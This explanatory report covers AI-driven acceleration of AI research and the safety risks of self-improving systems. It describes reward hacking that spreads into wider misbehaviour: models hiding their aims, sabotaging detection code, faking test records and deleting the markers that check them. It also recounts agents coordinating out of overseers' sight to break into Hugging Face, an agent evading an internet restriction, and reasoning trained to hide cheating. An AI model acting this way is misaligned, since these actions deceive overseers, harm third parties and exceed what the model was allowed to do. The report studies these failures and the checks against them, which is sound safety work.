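The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams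 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 implied by code output. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the code figures are from several months earlier and both estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

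In informal polls in October, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. If their labour really had become 12 times as effective, Greenblatt's formula would give an almost fourfold overall speed-up. Either the staff overestimated the gains or the gains applied to only part of their work.

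Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, so its estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's alone.

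The same visit also let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the document, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

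### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

A doubled pace of progress is not enough to determine $r$. Suppose a better model makes every researcher twice as productive, but the extra research makes the next model only slightly more useful. Progress would speed up once and then continue at the new rate. It would keep accelerating only if each new model added to the speed-up. A year of benchmark scores is too short to distinguish these cases clearly.

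thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the more alarming view that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The best support for this view comes from the unreleased models. With public models alone, one could explain the data as a single jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's newer internal models make that much harder to believe. METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or compute. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

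Reinforcement learning is another plausible explanation, and it requires much less help from AI in doing the research. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

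METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate without speeding up much further. If AI is driving the acceleration, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies that use AI as heavily should see a similar acceleration. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it is.

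*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, criticises benchmarks for favouring tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, Naam finds that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than popular forecasts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

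This is strong evidence against applying benchmark trends directly to research, but it conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released enough of it. Models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while their usefulness on messy projects grows slowly. In that case, $r$ would be lower than an estimate based on benchmark scores, because only the useful part of each improvement speeds up the next round of research.

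Sarma and colleagues found that AI companies don't regularly report how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas, or how much computing power they give to experiments that AI directs. Those figures would help show whether AI is starting to choose what to try or is mostly helping people carry out their own ideas faster.

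## What can go wrong when self-improvement runs unchecked, and what checks exist?

A self-improving system keeps whatever changes raise its score. Some of those changes may be harmful, and if nobody checks for harm, later rounds build on them. A model that becomes less safe while still working well is more dangerous than the collapses described earlier, which were easy to notice because the model stopped working, since its developer has good reason to keep using it.

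### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat at programming also misbehaves elsewhere. They told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks whose tests the model could fool. One cheat ended the test program early, so it reported success without testing anything.

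The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse on tasks where cheating earned nothing. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half its answers it reasoned about how to appear safe while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. One plausible explanation is that human writing associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

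Three remedies worked. The simplest was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to vary the safety training, because ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated on over 99% of tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

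*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. With an inoculation prompt, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

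Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance, which would be useful for training that a developer doesn't control. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a good way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more often. But after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every model trained without the documents. With five runs in one group and four in the other, complete separation in this direction would happen by chance once in 126 times. The documents alone raised the model's score on one of the measures, so some of the difference existed before it learned to cheat, but the result held without that measure. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

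The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every task when the training prompt invited it and almost never did once the researchers removed the invitation. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Learning to cheat also doesn't always lead to other misbehaviour. When researchers trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied programming tasks with exploitable tests, both learned to cheat often but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Both models discovered the cheats without documents or hints, so how a model learns to cheat may affect what else it learns.

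A system can also cheat without any change to its weights. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a search over agents that edit their own code, produced fake records of tests they had never run. Its designers tried to fix this by selecting for honest records, using markers in the logs to identify real tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to. The researchers found the trick because they could read the edit. Such an agent can become a parent of later agents, which would inherit the trick.

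### Safeguards that weaken as scores rise

Even a score that nobody can cheat measures only part of a model's behavior. A reward for correct mathematics does not depend on whether the model would help someone write a computer virus, so training can weaken the model's refusals without lowering its score.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended change "misevolution". They tested agents that improve by training their models, storing experiences, making tools or reorganising their own workflow. The table shows how two of the agents responded to requests for harmful code.

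| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past programming tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

"Succeeded" means the agent produced the harmful code. For the agent with a memory, fewer than half of the lost refusals became successes, so the fall in refusals overstates the practical harm.

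The optimised workflow produced three solutions and picked the best one. This looked harmless, but when a request was harmful, the selection step tended to pick the most complete answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

Memory could change an agent's behaviour suddenly. One simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, so by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The agent made the same mistake as a player in the bandit problem who keeps choosing one machine after a single lucky win.

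Shao and colleagues also found that models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe, even though the programs they practised on were harmless. Some of these models started as base models, which have had little safety training to lose. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) provide a better test in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, because their three small models already refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training with either Absolute Zero or a GRPO-based method, the models refused only 70–75%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

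*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after self-improvement without showing that self-improvement caused particular failures. This objection is serious for some of their results. When they gave agents software from the internet containing hidden malicious code, the best agent refused to use it only 7% of the time, but an agent that had never improved itself might have done just as badly. Asking the agent to check for safety first raised the refusal rate to 69%, which suggests that it had mostly not been checking.

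A cleaner approach is to hold the model fixed, let the agent gather experience only from harmless tasks, then test it on separate harmful ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses this design with simulated household robots. Researchers could also compare self-training with ordinary training on human examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so part of misevolution may be a side effect of any further training. Self-improvement would still add to the problem if it allowed many more rounds of training between safety tests.

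The available fixes restore only part of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues told the agent with a memory to treat past experiences as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its score before Absolute Zero.

Liu and colleagues instead try to protect the parts of the network that produce refusals. They multiply each internal feature's activity by its effect on the probability of a refusal, and select the features with the highest values, less than 2% of the total. During self-training, a penalty discourages changes to these features. They report that the resulting model is safer than one trained with a reward for safe answers, and that it loses little ability. However, the penalty's gradient, as printed in the paper, isn't zero when the features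 are unchanged, and would push each feature towards about 37% of its original strength. Their code may not have this problem, but someone should check the method before relying on it.

### One alarming sentence from Absolute Zero

When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with Absolute Zero, it produced a passage of reasoning that they called an "uh-oh moment". While inventing a programming problem, the model wrote that the aim was to outsmart groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

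The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a dangerous goal. The proposer was supposed to write problems that were difficult for the solver, and the model's training data included plenty of fiction about machines that outwit people. Zhao and colleagues did not show that the passage affected anything the model did. The refusal experiments are much stronger evidence of harm from Absolute Zero, because they measured behaviour over hundreds of requests. But the passage does show that a loop with no human-written problems can produce text that its designers neither asked for nor expected, and that they may notice it only by reading the output.

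### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software weaknesses, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened.

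OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages while looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already produce answers that would look right, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had found those answers. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

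The message board had a similar effect to training because it made one agent's discovery available to all the others, although the agents were taking a test, not training on their own output. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

The board also gave agents more reason to explore. An agent working alone has little reason to try an experiment that will probably ruin its own task. With the board, agents that had little chance of success ran such experiments so that others could use the results.

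The incident is poor evidence about how often agents would attack a company during ordinary work, because OpenAI asked the agents to break into software and gave them tasks with no honest solution. But impossible tasks are common in self-improvement. Automatically written tests often reject correct solutions, and a proposer can easily write problems that have no answer. If training rewards an agent for cheating on such a task, the next version will cheat more readily.

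eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by announcing tighter limits on network access and permissions in August and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It started that run on 28 August. In September, an agent got past a restriction on internet access, this time during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools.

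We still don't know whether earlier training had taught the agents to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their review did not cover incidents during training.

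### Losing sight of what a model is learning

The investigators could work out the agents' motives largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning in words. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained small-scale falsification of action records, but the agents did not seem to try to alter their reasoning. Reinforcement learning may make written reasoning less useful as evidence, because a reward for the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to be readable.

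A mild problem appeared in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed languages within a single solution. In a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a worse problem in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Training against suspicious reasoning may therefore produce a model that still cheats but whose reasoning looks innocent.

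Closely related models tend to miss the same errors, as the reward-model ensembles did. Suppose a checker misses 20% of harmful outputs. Adding a second checker with independent errors would reduce this to 4%, but adding a copy of the first might barely reduce it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that repeated training can make this problem worse, because a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and may end up with the same blind spots.

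Training data can also carry traits that filtering doesn't detect. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same or nearly the same base model. In self-training, the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it usually share a starting point, so removing every harmful sentence from the data may not stop a harmful tendency from being passed on.

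Chen and colleagues see the greatest danger in systems that rewrite their own standard of success with no person reviewing the result. Few of the papers they survey study such systems. But they note that AI companies choose what to publish about their most advanced work, so these systems may be more common than the published research suggests.

An outsider could also exploit the lack of supervision. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside an AI company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of an agent could subtly change the company's future models, and those models might then help build their successors.

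### Tests, boundaries and human approval

The most basic check is a set of safety tests that the loop never trains on or uses to choose between versions. If a developer picks the best of many versions by test score, the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents that each pass half of a 500-task test on average. The top scorer will typically score about five percentage points too high by chance. The developer needs new tasks to find its real score.

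Safety tests also have to resemble real use. Anthropic's cheating model would have passed a review that tested only chat. The tests need to be large as well. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, a test of 500 tasks has a 39% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 tasks. These estimates assume that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested.

Limits on where agents can act reduce the damage from anything the tests miss. The Hugging Face attack showed that these limits must also cover contact between agents and any internal services they share. But the limits also restrict what agents can learn. An agent with no internet access can't practise open-ended search, and one that can't run programs can't use an executor to check its work.

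Human approval between rounds works best when people can read the change. At an hour each, one person could review 80 edited agents in two working weeks. Nobody can read a weight update that changes billions of numbers, so reviewers have to rely on tests of the resulting model. Chen and colleagues find that most published systems already use a compromise, in which the system scores its own improvements automatically while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. These audits can miss a problem if people check only the score the system was trying to raise.

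### Thresholds and safety cases

Some AI companies have promised stronger precautions once their models can do enough AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for this ability. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

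The test based on speed could come too late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, so about three more generations of models could appear during the three months it takes to confirm that pace. Speed is also hard to measure, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's pace showed.

Companies can also change their promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports Anthropic's more recent position that it would slow down or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

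OpenAI has proposed writing a safety case before a large training run begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. The developer has to explain why the system is safe instead of waiting for someone to find a fault.

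A safety case for training would be harder to write than one for deployment, because the trained model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict what the model will discover and how its other behaviour will change. The experiment by Jose and Stastny is discouraging, because their model passed many checks of its attitude to cheating and training then changed it in the opposite direction to the one they had hoped for. A more realistic safety case might make fewer claims about what the model will learn and argue instead that the model can't access outside systems during training, and that the developer will test it at fixed points and stop the run if specified results occur.

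### Outside evaluators and calls to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to do the same.

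METR's visits to both companies show what such evaluators can contribute. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and reached their own conclusions about the agents' motives. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they could state whether it had removed anything important. A permanent evaluator could also see problems during training, before they led to an incident. However, a company that invites evaluators can usually ask them to leave.

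Later that month, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

| Check | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes, for large developers |
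| EU AI Act | Yes, for providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
| The EU's Code of Practice | No, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act |
| Companies' self-improvement thresholds | Only where a law requires the company to follow its own framework |
| Safety cases before large training runs | No |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | No |
| White House accord | No |

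The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for breaking it. Developers can revise the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons, so the law mostly holds them to promises they wrote themselves.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the California and EU rules. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to models used internally only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This is a significant gap for self-improvement, because a company can spend months using a model to build its successor before releasing either one. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, parts of which go beyond what the law requires.

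Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. A binding rule would help a cautious company most, since its competitors would have to bear the same costs. But a rule that applied only at release would not cover most of the risks described here.

### Is the danger overstated?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a mild form of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because developers use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thought attempts to have models improve other models had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. The evidence on self-training is also somewhat reassuring, because most of the loops stalled within a few rounds instead of running away.

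Many of the alarming experiments were artificial. Anthropic's researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. Jose and Stastny made honest solutions fail. The misevolution studies mostly measured refusals, and a model that refuses less often has not necessarily acquired goals of its own. Developers can also retrain a model or go back to an earlier version.

These arguments support the claim that today's systems are unlikely to escape human control more strongly than the claim that they are safe to leave unsupervised. A loop can do harm without running away, as when agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on a test. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI says that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and can't assume that safety research will keep up.

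How the attack ended also supports both sides. It faded on 12 July because it had produced little that helped deceive the scorer and because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, had reached the end of their runs. Eight days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.
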